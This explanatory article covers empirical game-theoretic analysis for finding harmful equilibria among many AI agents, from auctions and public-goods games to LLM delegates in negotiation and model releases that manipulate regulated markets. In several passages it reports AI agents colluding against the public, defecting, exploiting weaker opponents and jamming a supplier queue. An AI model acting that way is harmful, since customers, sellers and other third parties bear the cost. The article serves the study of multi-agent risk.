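# Empirical game-theoretic analysis for finding harmful equilibria among many AI agents

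## Games estimated from simulation

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a method for predicting how agents will behave when their interaction is too complicated to write down as equations. An analyst runs the agents in a simulator many times, estimates what each agent earns under each combination of behaviours, and looks for combinations in which no agent could earn more by changing only its own behaviour. Computer scientists developed the method in the early 2000s to study auctions and trading programs. AI agents that act for people and firms raise the same question on a larger scale: how will they end up behaving towards one another, and how harmful could the result be?

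Testing each agent alone does not show how agents will behave together. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that developers build and test their systems in isolation, and they classified failures between agents by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, meaning they fail to fit their actions together. Agents with different goals may reach an outcome where one of them could be made better off without making the others worse off, which Hammond and colleagues count as conflict even if nobody fights. Agents may also collude by cooperating in a market where the public wants them to compete.

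One of their experiments used two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. The researchers trained one copy on American driving rules, under which cars move to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move to the left. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenarios, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each model had learned a good rule, and testing it on its home roads would presumably have revealed no problem. A more capable model would have the same trouble if it could not find out in time which rule the other car follows.

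Hammond and colleagues call for simulations of whole populations, evaluations with several agents at once, and more use of evolutionary game theory, which tracks how successful behaviours spread. They warn that a simulation faithful enough to predict anything tends to be too big to analyse. Running a large population of the most advanced language models would also cost too much, so they suggest using smaller models, fine-tuned to stand in for the large ones within a restricted domain. However, a simulation only shows what follows if the agents behave as the programmer set them up to. Game theory supplies the tools for working out whether any of the agents, or their owners, would rather switch to something else.

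### Players, payoffs and regret

A game has players, and each player has a set of strategies. A strategy is a rule for acting in every situation the player might meet, so a trained policy is one strategy, and so is a language model together with its prompt. A strategy profile consists of one strategy for each player. The payoff function gives each player a number for each profile, which measures how well that player does. Players may also randomise by using a mixture, which is a probability distribution over strategies. The payoff of a mixture is the average payoff over the profiles it can produce.

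Now hold the other players' strategies still. A best response is a strategy that earns the remaining player the most against them, and regret is the difference between that amount and what the player earns at present. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of the field, give the formula. Write σ for the profile, σ₋ᵢ for the part of it that belongs to everyone except player i, Sᵢ for the strategies open to i, and uᵢ for i's payoff. Then the regret of player i is

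εᵢ(σ) = max { uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) : s ∈ Sᵢ } − uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)

and the regret of the whole profile is the largest regret of any player in it. A Nash equilibrium is a profile with zero regret, so that nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. An ε-equilibrium is a profile with regret of at most ε.

Suppose each driver in the two-car example gets 1 if the road clears and 0 if it doesn't. Both moving left is an equilibrium, since a driver who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, and both moving right is another. If one moves left and the other moves right, the regret is 1, because either driver could go from 0 to 1 by switching. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin. Left and right both earn an average of 0.5 against a driver who tosses a coin, so neither driver can gain by changing strategy. The regret is zero but the ambulance is stuck half the time, so an equilibrium can still have a bad outcome.

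### Building the game from runs

A textbook game specifies its payoff function, but an analyst studying a market full of trading programs has at best a simulator.

The analyst begins with a handful of strategies for each player, usually rules already proposed or seen in use. The simulator runs each profile many times, because chance affects both the environment and the agents' choices, and the average payoffs become that profile's entry in a table called the empirical game. Standard algorithms then find candidate equilibria in this game. The analyst tests each candidate by simulating every profile in which one player alone switches strategy and checking whether that player gains. With three players and three strategies each, a candidate without mixed strategies has at most six such profiles, two per player. Checking a candidate therefore usually takes much less computation than finding one.

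Wellman, Kim and Duong (2013), in *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains*, describe the procedure in enough detail to reproduce. They set a regret threshold and two sample sizes, a small one for first evaluating a profile and a larger one for confirming it. A candidate equilibrium stays unconfirmed while the database lacks runs for some deviation from it. It is rejected if a deviation gains more than the threshold and confirmed if none does. When no candidate survives, the program simulates more profiles, starting with those that add the successful deviation to the strategies it beat. An outer loop searches beyond the current list for a strategy that would beat the equilibria found so far, adds it, and solves the enlarged game again. (Later methods use reinforcement learning for this search.) The loop ends when no new strategy beats the surviving equilibria or, as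 the paper's authors acknowledge is more common, when time runs out.

Their own application was a network security protocol under which computers accept new connections only through an introduction from an existing contact. The designers had already shown by simulation that the network resists attack if everyone follows the rules, but not whether each computer's owner would choose to follow them. In the equilibria, compliance was substantial though not universal, and it was enough to meet the protocol's basic security goals. The analysis was manageable because it only had to determine whether each computer's strategy complied, not exactly what the computer would do. A search for harmful equilibria can often rely on a similarly coarse distinction.

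The empirical game is a model that includes only the strategies someone put in. The full game, which includes every strategy the simulator allows, is usually far larger, and an equilibrium of the empirical game may not be an equilibrium of the full game. The averaged payoffs also have sampling error, and the simulator only approximates the world.

### Three bidders and three fractions

The survey by Wellman and colleagues works through a numerical example in which three bidders compete for three goods, sold one after another by sealed bid. The highest bidder wins each good and pays its own bid. Before each sale, a bidder calculates how much the next good would add to the value of what it already holds, ignoring later sales, and bids a fixed fraction of that amount. The fraction is the bidder's strategy and can be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. A bidder using a lower fraction wins less often but keeps more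 of the value when it wins.

Three bidders with three strategies make 27 profiles. The bidders are interchangeable, however, so all that matters is how many of them use each fraction, and only ten distinct profiles remain. The authors ran each one 10,000 times. From the point of view of a single bidder, the average payoffs come out like this:

| The other two bid | Payoff from 0.3 | Payoff from 0.5 | Payoff from 0.7 |
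|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

In every row, 0.7 earns less than 0.5, so 0.5 dominates 0.7, and a bidder who cares about its payoff will never use 0.7. This leaves only the three rows in which neither of the other bidders uses 0.7. In those rows 0.3 earns more than 0.5 (51.5 to 44.2, 44.7 to 40.9 and 36.9 to 36.8), which eliminates 0.5 too. The only equilibrium is therefore for all three bidders to use 0.3. The fraction 0.7 has to be eliminated first because 0.3 doesn't dominate 0.5 in the full table. Against one rival at 0.5 and one at 0.7, a bidder earns more with 0.5 than with 0.3.

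The last step depends on a payoff difference of only 0.1, which a small sampling error could reverse. The profile in which all three bidders play 0.5 has a regret of 0.1, so it counts as a second equilibrium for an analyst who tolerates an ε of 0.1. The two equilibria are far apart, with each bidder earning 51.5 in one and 36.8 in the other.

When all three bidders use the same fraction, the same bidders win the same goods whatever that fraction is, and each keeps the part of the value that it did not bid. Dividing the table's 51.5 by 0.7, 36.8 by 0.5 and 22.0 by 0.3 should then give the same number, and it nearly does, with all three results between 73 and 74. So moving from 0.5 to 0.3 creates no additional value and only shifts money from the seller to the bidders, reducing the seller's revenue from about 110 to about 66.

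The answer also depends on which bidding fractions and how many bidders the table includes. The lowest fraction on the list is 0.3, and a bidder at 0.2 might do better. When 0.4 was tested, it earned 50.48 against two bidders at 0.3, just short of the 51.5 from staying at 0.3, so all bidding 0.3 remains an equilibrium with that option added. Averaging the neighbouring entries instead of running new simulations would have led to the same conclusion, but its estimate of 47.85 is 2.63 too low. With five bidders, all bidding 0.3 is no longer an equilibrium, because each earns 37.6 and one who moves alone to 0.5 earns 39.2.

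### The quarrel with agent-based modelling

Agent-based modelling, in which the modeller gives many interacting agents rules and observes what happens when the simulation runs, predates empirical game-theoretic analysis. It developed in the social sciences as an alternative to mainstream economic theory. Its pioneers tended to drop the assumptions of strict rationality and equilibrium and to borrow instead from evolution and the study of adaptive systems.

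Wellman and colleagues think this is too flexible, because a free choice of rules can produce almost any outcome. They care about the outcomes that would follow if the agents pursued their interests, perhaps imperfectly. In the auction, for example, a simulation of three bidders at 0.7 would give each of them 22.0, but it would be a poor forecast because any one of them could get 29.9 by moving to 0.5.

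Hammond and colleagues, who recommend agent-based models, however, find the "static" notion of equilibrium limited when agents keep adapting to one another. Learning agents may never reach an equilibrium, in which case it is a poor prediction of their behavior. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning rule, finds the best policy under modest conditions when one agent learns alone, but several agents using it together can cycle through policies without settling. In some of the learning setups that theorists have studied, chaos becomes the normal case as the number of agents grows.

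It's not clear how deep the disagreement goes. In their routing study, Wellman and colleagues treat equilibrium as a starting point and welcome behavioural theories or any other information that improves the forecast. Some of the earliest work on empirical games used evolutionary dynamics alongside equilibrium. But the game-theoretic side still insists on testing whether any agent would gain by departing. That test seems worth the effort for anyone worried about bad outcomes. A harmful pattern may break up by itself if an agent can profit by leaving it, but if the pattern has zero regret, no agent has a reason of its own to leave.

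### From supply chains to a method with a name

Wellman and colleagues trace the idea of a game with a deliberately limited set of strategies to a 2000 paper by Armantier and co-authors. The earliest explicit game model they could find estimated from simulated strategies is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation, on bidders who form a supply chain through an auction. Walsh then joined an IBM group that was simulating the digital economy it expected. Their 2002 paper was the first to argue openly for finding equilibria in games estimated this way. It dealt with up to twenty agents, but only three strategies. *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, 2006) introduced the name. "Empirical" refers to the use of simulation, sampling and search, whereas most game theorists at the time worked by deduction.

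*Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, by Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, is the early study closest to the problem of harmful equilibria. It examines the 2003 Trading Agent Competition, in which research teams entered programs that played rival computer makers, six to a game, buying parts and selling PCs over a simulated year of 220 days. Suppliers set their prices by how much of their capacity was still free, so parts cost half the base price on the opening day and never less afterwards. A huge order on the opening day is profitable for any single agent. If all six place one, their costs are sunk before they know how many PCs customers will want. When demand turns out to be low, they can only cut prices, and nothing keeps those prices at a profitable level. Holding back doesn't help an individual agent either, because the early buyers have taken the suppliers'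 capacity and later parts are scarce and expensive. Each agent that buys early therefore gives the others more reason to do the same.

By the second practice round, most agents were buying this way. For the second semi-final, the University of Michigan team that wrote the paper changed its agent, Deep Maize, to jam the queue. On the opening day, Deep Maize asked each supplier for 85,000 units of every component, or 170 days of production, for delivery by day 30. No supplier could meet the request, but the rules made each one reserve capacity while it offered what it could, and rivals further back in the queue got very little. In the heat with Deep Maize, three of the six agents made money, and a fourth would have if not for a connection failure in one game. In the heat without it, all six lost money, with average losses ranging from $4.8 million to $29.9 million a game.

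Two heats of nine games are weak evidence, because the entrants differed and demand is random. The team had spotted the danger by reading the rules, and had only intuition about what jamming would do. They built the empirical game after the tournament to explain what had happened, and it confirmed that jamming had raised profits for the whole field as well as for Deep Maize. The journal version, *Strategic Interactions in a Supply Chain Game* (Wellman, Estelle and colleagues, 2005), describes the entrants as having been on their way to a "self destructive, mutually unprofitable equilibrium". The organisers rewrote the suppliers' pricing rule for 2004.

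A tournament tests only the combinations of agents that its draw produces. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* ran archived agents from the 2005 competition against each other in extensive simulations and found interactions that had never appeared in the tournament.

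## What makes an equilibrium harmful

In the ambulance example, the drivers who clear the road and the drivers who toss coins both have zero regret. To tell such equilibria apart, an analyst needs a second measure, which scores how well each profile turns out, and a minimum acceptable score. An equilibrium is harmful if it scores below that minimum.

Choosing a measure of harm means deciding whose interests count. Most work adds up the players' payoffs. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) mainly use this total in *D3C*, a method by which learning agents take on a share of one another's rewards, but they also derive a version of their results for the worst-off agent. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) shows that the lowest total cost can be unevenly divided. It models 200 commuters on a simplified Amsterdam metro, half starting in the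 west and half in the east. On the network as it stood before 2018, the equilibrium has the lowest possible total travel cost, but the cost per commuter is about 62 for one side of the city and about 35 for the other.

The standard for calling an equilibrium harmful has to come from what the players could have reached together, or from outside the game, such as from a law or a safety requirement. It can't be whether some player gets less than it could have guaranteed itself whatever the others did, because in any Nash equilibrium every player already gets at least that much. A player who was getting less would switch to the guaranteed strategy.

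An equilibrium can also harm people who aren't players in the game. In the supply chain tournament, the rush to buy on the opening day hurt the agents who were buying, but in the auction with three bidders, the loser is the seller, who has no move in the game. When the bidders settle on the fraction 0.3 instead of 0.5, they gain at the seller's expense, so any measure based only on their payoffs improves. Adding the seller's payoff doesn't reveal the harm either, because the total is about 220 in both cases. Collusion between shops harms customers in a similar way. A search for equilibria that are bad for the players would rank successful collusion among the best outcomes, so the simulator also has to record what happens to the customers.

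### Keeping and contributing

The public goods game is the standard example of players harming themselves. Each of n players has a unit worth 1 and either keeps it or contributes it to a common fund. The fund doubles all contributions and divides the result equally among all n players, including those who kept their unit. If k players contribute, each player receives 2k/n from the fund, and those who kept their unit have an additional 1. Each player therefore gets 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if everyone keeps their unit.

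A player who stops contributing keeps its unit but loses 2/n, its share of what that unit added to the fund. The net gain is 1 − 2/n no matter what the others do, which is 0.5 with four players and about 0.97 with 64. Keeping the unit is the dominant strategy for any n above 2, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to keep theirs, and each player gets half of what it would get if everyone contributed.

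The larger group has the same best and worst outcomes as the smaller one, but the temptation to keep is almost twice as strong. The damage is also harder to notice when one player switches to keeping. Each switch lowers the group's total by 1 in both groups, but every other player loses 0.5 in a group of four and only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

Overuse of a shared resource follows the same logic, because each user gets the full benefit of using more but bears only a fraction of the harm. Michailidis and colleagues include an example based on Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes traffic slower. In their road network, 200 commuters have a total travel cost of 300 in equilibrium. When a free link is added between two points, each commuter has a reason to use it, the roads on either side fill up, and the equilibrium cost rises to 400. The total would still be 300 if all the commuters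 ignored the link. An extra option can therefore make everyone worse off, which matters for empirical game-theoretic analysis because it works by adding strategies to a game.

### The worst equilibrium and the best

The price of anarchy expresses this kind of loss as a ratio. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the idea in 1999. For a game with costs,

price of anarchy = cost of the worst equilibrium ÷ lowest attainable cost

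and for a game with payoffs the analyst divides the best attainable total by the total in the worst equilibrium, so that 1 always means no loss. The road network with the extra link has a price of anarchy of 400/300, or about 1.33, and the public goods game has one of 2. The price of stability is the same ratio with the best equilibrium in place of the worst.

The driver example shows why both ratios are useful. The drivers' best equilibrium clears the road every time and their worst, the coin tosses, clears it half the time, so the price of anarchy is 2 and the price of stability is 1. A convention about which way to move would solve the problem. The public goods game has only one equilibrium, so the two ratios are equal, and both are 2. No convention would help there, and someone would have to change the payoffs. *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games* (Ahunbay,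 2025) notes that researchers have drawn practical conclusions from poor prices of anarchy, reading them as arguments against selling goods in sequence by sealed bid, the format of the auction with three bidders.

These definitions assume that players randomise independently, which agents reading the same signal may not do. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, from 1974, drops the assumption. Imagine a device that draws a whole profile from a distribution π and tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by departing from the strategy drawn for it. In symbols, for every player i, every strategy sᵢ that the device might draw and every alternative tᵢ,

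Σ π(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0

where the sum runs over everything the other players might do. For the drivers, the device could be a roadside sign that shows "left" or "right" with equal probability. Each driver still moves left half the time, just as with the coins, but now the road always clears.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so the worst correlated equilibrium is at least as bad as the worst Nash equilibrium. It is also much easier to find, which makes it a useful first screen. Ahunbay points out that the conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear inequalities whose number grows only polynomially with the size of the game, so linear programming can handle them efficiently.

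### How hard it is to find a bad one

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, though finding one can be slow. Checking whether a game has a harmful one is harder still. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows of such a method or has proved that none exists.

Gilboa and Zemel proved the first hardness results of this type for equilibria in 1989. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, obtained many of them from a single construction. They turn any logical formula into a two-player game that always has an equilibrium in which each player gets 0. The game also has an equilibrium in which each player gets 1, but only if some choice of true and false values makes the formula true. Deciding whether the game has the better equilibrium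 is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula can be made true. The same construction shows that it is NP-hard to tell whether a game has more than one equilibrium, so an analyst who has found a harmless equilibrium can't in general rule out others quickly.

In that construction, however, the bad equilibrium is obvious and the good one is hard to find. A search for harm needs a result for the reverse case. *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (Bilò and Mavronicolas, 2019) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which every player gets at most a given amount, or in which the total is at most a given amount. This holds even for two players in symmetric positions with payoffs of only 0 or 1. The game used in the proof also encodes a formula with n variables, where n is at least 5. If the formula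 has no solution, both players get at least 1/2 in every equilibrium. If it has one, there are further equilibria in which each player gets at most 2/n. With 100 variables, that is at most 0.02, so the equilibria that are hard to find can be far worse than all the others.

Deciding whether a three-player game has an equilibrium that meets given payoff limits is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, according to *Approximating the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2018). The price of anarchy is also hard to compute because it requires finding both the worst equilibrium and the best outcome. Gemp and colleagues call it intractable in general and have their agents estimate an upper bound that applies only near the agents' current behaviour.

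Tolerating some regret makes the search for equilibria faster. *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2016) considers two-player games with n strategies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. Such a game always has an ε-equilibrium, in which no player's regret exceeds ε, that uses only about (log n)/ε² strategies per player, and an algorithm can try all the small combinations. This takes roughly n^((log n)/ε²) steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential, and the method extends to ε-equilibria with low payoffs. The paper also proves that for ε below 1/8, no algorithm can do much better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that solving a standard type of logical formula takes time exponential in the number of variables.

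OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026, and Anthropic also refuted it in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The lower bound has therefore lost its support, but this doesn't by itself provide a faster search. The new algorithms also haven't helped in practice so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input small enough to fit in a computer. The NP-hardness results never depended on the hypothesis.

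All of this applies to games in which the number of strategies grows, but a typical empirical game has few. With two players and three strategies each, there are only 49 ways to choose which strategies the players use with positive probability, and a linear program can check each for an equilibrium with low payoffs. With 20 strategies each, there are about a trillion. In a small game, finding these equilibria is therefore usually easier than determining whether the payoff table includes the strategies that matter.

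### Worst cases that learners leave

A search that ranks equilibria by harm favours extreme cases, which real agents may never reach. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about congestion games, in which players choose resources such as roads and each resource costs more as more players use it. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the total cost in the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost. When costs rise linearly from zero or above, a standard theorem shows that this ratio is at most 5/2, and theorists have built games whose worst equilibrium reaches that limit. Piliouras and colleagues prove that those equilibria are unstable and that learning tends to move away from them.

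One of these games has three players and six resources, and the cost of using a resource equals the number of players using it. Each player can take a short route of two resources or a long route of three. If all take their short routes, no resource is shared and each player's cost is 2. If all take their long routes, each player has one resource alone and shares each of the other two with one other player, for a cost of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A player who switches alone to the short route shares one resource with one other player and the second with two others, for a cost of 2 + 3 = 5. Regret is therefore zero, and the long routes form an equilibrium at 5/2 times the optimal cost.

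But the player is exactly indifferent between the two routes. If each of the others takes the short route with probability q, the long route costs 5 + q and the short one 5 − 3q. Even the slightest chance that the others will leave makes leaving the better choice, which gives the others more reason to leave too. The indifference comes from the game's design, because making the ratio as high as possible requires adjusting the costs until the players lose nothing by switching. For a broad class of smooth learning rules, Piliouras and colleagues show that agents starting from random mixtures have zero probability of ending up at such a point. The drivers' coin tosses are similarly fragile. If one driver goes left even slightly more than half the time, the other does best by always going left.

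An empirical search would handle these cases badly, because sampling error will break an exact tie and the search will keep or reject the equilibrium by luck. A search that tolerates some regret will usually keep it. One remedy, which takes little computation, is to give every other player a small chance of doing something else and recompute the regret. With a 5% chance, the long route costs 5.05 and the short one 4.85, so the equilibrium fails this test. The public goods equilibrium passes, because keeping beats contributing by 1 − 2/n whatever the other players do.

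The result therefore doesn't apply to every bad equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues accept that an equilibrium normally attracts nearby learners if each player would lose by leaving it, and one of their own examples can be very bad. Two agents choose between A and B, and each pays 11 if they choose the same. If the first takes A and the second B, each pays 10, and the other way round each pays 1. Both of the unequal choices are equilibria, and one costs ten times as much as the other. An agent in the bad one stays put unless it thinks the other has more than a 1 in 11 chance of switching. Agents starting from random mixtures seldom end up there, but agents that start there have no reason to leave. (The example also shows a weakness of the ratio. Adding 10 to every cost changes nobody's behaviour, yet the price of anarchy drops from 10 to about 1.8. A standard stated as a level of cost avoids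 this problem.)

Even an unstable equilibrium can matter if agents start there or something holds them there. Deployed agents don't start from random mixtures. A firm may ship thousands of copies with the same default setting, and if that default is the long route and no copy experiments, none will discover that anything has improved. A contract could also hold agents in place, as could an owner who revises their instructions once a year. Leaving may also be slow. Under replicator dynamics, where strategies spread when they do better than average, players in the game above who begin with a 1% chance of taking the short route need about 26 units of time to reach 50%. Starting from 0.1%, they need about 251. The starting point and the speed of adjustment therefore matter as well as the regret when assessing a bad equilibrium.

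### Failures that are not equilibria

Harm can also occur in profiles that no agent would want to stay in. The two language-model drivers trained on different countries' rules blocked the road in most of their scenarios, though either could have cleared it by switching sides. A search for Nash equilibria discards such a profile, and it would also miss several other kinds of failure.

The search tests only departures by a single player, so it can miss what coalitions would do. In the public goods game with four players, it is an equilibrium for every player to contribute nothing, but three players could agree to contribute and get 1.5 each instead of 1. That agreement would do good, but one among sellers to raise prices might not, even if no seller would gain by raising its price alone. Bilò and Mavronicolas discuss a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which no group can change strategy together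 so that all its members gain. Testing every group soon becomes impossible as the number of players grows, since 64 players can form more than 10¹⁹ groups. But if one company owns several of the agents, the analyst can treat them as a single player, so that the ordinary test covers their joint departures.

Agents may also never settle. Piliouras and colleagues describe a large population of drivers choosing between two identical roads, where the delay grows as the p-th power of the traffic. The only equilibrium is an even split, which is also the best outcome, so the price of anarchy is 1. But if drivers learn by shifting towards whichever road was faster, and react too strongly, they overshoot and traffic swings back and forth for ever. As the reaction grows stronger, the average delay approaches 2ᵖ times the optimum, or 16 times when p is 4. A Nash search over the choice of road would find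 only the even split. It could find the swings if each strategy were a complete learning rule and the simulator ran the rules against each other for long enough. Michailidis and colleagues measure such cases with the price of learning, which is the expected cost at each moment of learning divided by the optimal cost.

Cascades, in which one agent's failure sets off the next, are harder to classify. Suppose every trading program sells when the price falls by a certain amount. This rule may be each program's best response to the others, in which case a crash is a rare event within an equilibrium. A Nash search can reveal the crash, but only if the simulator includes the initial shock and the analyst looks beyond average payoffs. An event with a 1 in 10,000 probability per run has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs. If the cascade starts from a malfunction that no owner would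 choose, a test of incentives does not apply.

Copies of one model can make the same mistake at the same time. If two firms use independently built models that each misread one input in a hundred, both will misread the same input about once in 10,000 cases. If they use copies of the same model, both could misread the same input once in a hundred cases. Running the copies on shared inputs would reveal these shared mistakes, even without a search for equilibria. The Nash test can help explain why the firms ended up with the same model. If that model is the most accurate one available, neither firm gains by switching, even when their shared mistakes put other people at risk.

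## The choice of an AI agent as a move in a game

When a firm has an AI agent negotiate for it, the firm chooses the agent by picking a model, writing a prompt or buying a program. The agent then makes the offers and decides when to accept. If the other side does the same, the two firms are still the players, but each firm's strategy is now its choice of agent. Game theorists call this a meta-game because each move in it is a complete way of playing another game, in this case the negotiation.

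The empirical method suits meta-games well because the models on the market already form a list of strategies. It also works for firms choosing pricing algorithms and for agents whose strategies are written as code.

### A payoff table of delegates

To fill in the table, the analyst has every delegate play many times against every other delegate and against a copy of itself, then records the average payoffs. With 13 models, a negotiation between a buyer and a seller needs 169 pairings, because each model can take either side. A 14th model adds 27 more.

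Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six language models on several games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. When they played once, the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time and the other five models almost always defected. If those habits were exact, the payoffs to a user who picks the delegate on the left would be:

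| Delegate | Against a model that defects | Against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A model that defects | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The choice of model is also a prisoner's dilemma. The defecting model gets a higher payoff against either opponent, so in the only equilibrium both users pick it and get 1 each, although each would get 1.5 if both picked GPT-4o.

This simplified table comes close to the measured results. It predicts an average of 1.17 for a defecting model against the six models, including a copy of itself, and 0.67 for GPT-4o. In the experiment, the five defecting models averaged between 1.06 and 1.28, and GPT-4o averaged 0.72.

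In an equilibrium of such a table, no user would gain by switching to another delegate on the list, but the delegates themselves may still play badly. If GPT-4o were the only model available, choosing it would be an equilibrium, even though the user loses half a point against either opponent because GPT-4o tends to cooperate. A mixture can also describe market shares, for example, 70% of users on one model and 30% on another. The list is never complete, because the same model with a different prompt is a different strategy.

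### What an average score hides

In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025) built a payoff table for agents that divide a set of items which each side values differently. The agents were nine variants of language models, reinforcement-learning agents and simple rules. The researchers found the table's equilibria and judged the agents there by regret, total welfare and envy-freeness, which means that neither side would rather have the other's share. To see how much chance affected the results, they used bootstrapping, which involves drawing new samples from the recorded games and checking how much the results vary between samples.

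OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o gave the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. The Gemini and Claude models showed systematic weaknesses against a rigid strategy called Tough. Gradually adding strategic advice to the prompt reduced blatant mistakes.

An average score can easily hide a weakness of this kind because it counts every opponent equally. One bad result against Tough makes little difference among ten or so others. But if Tough does well against the most popular models, more people will choose it, and the bad result will become common.

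A good average can be misleading in the same way. In one game run by Tewolde and colleagues, the small model Qwen3-30B did second best against an equal mix of the six models. After the simulated users switched to models that earned more, it did second worst. It had presumably been doing well by exploiting the models that users abandoned.

Rankings also depend on which games and rivals the analyst includes. GPT-4o was one of the two best models in the bargaining study, but it was clearly the worst in *CoopEval*, which used different games and mostly newer models.

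A better delegate for one side may harm the other. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 5,000 negotiation games and over 30 models, finds that more capable models increase the joint gains but also take more from weaker opponents. A user whose opponent switches to a more capable model may therefore have to do the same, just to avoid a worse outcome than before.

### A release that changes the rules

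Every new model adds a strategy to the meta-game. An extra option can make everyone worse off, as the free link did for commuters in the road network. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied the effect of adding options when the strategies are language models. Their data came from GLEE, a benchmark they had helped build for other purposes, and covered 13 models, 80,100 simulated games and 1,320 configurations of rules and stakes.

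There are three kinds of games. In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value with each round of delay. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. In persuasion, a seller who knows whether a product is good tries to convince a buyer who doesn't.

Two players, Alice and Bob, each choose a model. A regulator chooses the rules, such as whether the players know each other's private information, how they may communicate and how many rounds they have. This gives 8 sets of rules for bargaining, 12 for negotiation and 8 for persuasion. For each set, the researchers built the payoff table, computed its equilibria and averaged the fairness of the outcomes. The regulator picks the rules with the highest average fairness. In separate calculations, it maximises efficiency instead. In bargaining, fairness is 1 − 4(p − 0.5)², where p is Alice's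 share, so an equal split scores 1 and a 55–45 split scores 0.99.

One bargaining example begins with four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama. The regulator's best rules allow messages, limit bargaining to 12 rounds and keep private how much each player loses by waiting. Then a fifth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, comes out.

| Situation | Alice's model | Bob's model | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
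|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| After it, under the old rules | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| After it, under the new rules | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

If the regulator left the rules alone, Alice would switch to the new model and fairness would drop to 0.976. The regulator can bring it back up to 0.990 by making each player's patience public. Under those rules neither player uses Gemini 1.5 Pro, yet Alice has gained 0.03 from its release and Bob has lost 0.04.

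The new model matters only because of what Alice would do with it under the old rules. Nobody uses it in the final equilibrium, under the public-patience rules. The pair of models used there was already an equilibrium under those rules before the release, because removing an unused strategy gives no player a reason to switch. The regulator had instead chosen rules that scored 1.000, but the release made them worse. Changing the rules raises Bob's payoff from 0.40 to 0.46, which is still lower than it was before the release. Someone who monitored only which models people use would not see that the new model caused this loss.

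Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. A release counts as an instance if the regulator changes the rules, one player gains while the other loses, and neither player uses the new model in the resulting equilibrium.

To measure how common the effect is, they examined every case in which one model joins a set of two to twelve others, a total of 53,079 releases for each kind of game and each objective. The old rules were no longer the regulator's best choice after 43% to 53% of these releases. Up to about three in ten of the releases that moved the two players' payoffs in opposite directions were Poisoned Apples. New models often improved the outcome when the regulator was maximising efficiency, but often worsened it when the objective was fairness. The declines tended to come from models that nobody used.

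The number of comparisons makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because they all reuse results from the same 13 models. The 80,100 games are spread over 28 sets of rules with 169 pairings each, which leaves about 17 games per table entry, and those 17 mix different stakes and degrees of patience. The bargaining example depends on fairness differences of 0.01 to 0.024, which errors in the averages could plausibly reverse. The confidence intervals for the main rates reflect only the number of releases, not the sampling error in the payoffs. A bootstrap like the one in the bargaining study would show how many of the Poisoned Apples remain once that error is included.

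The regulator also judges each set of rules by the average over its equilibria. A set with one excellent equilibrium and one terrible one could therefore be chosen, so a regulator worried about harm would want to look at the worst equilibrium separately.

### Giving the regulator a ban

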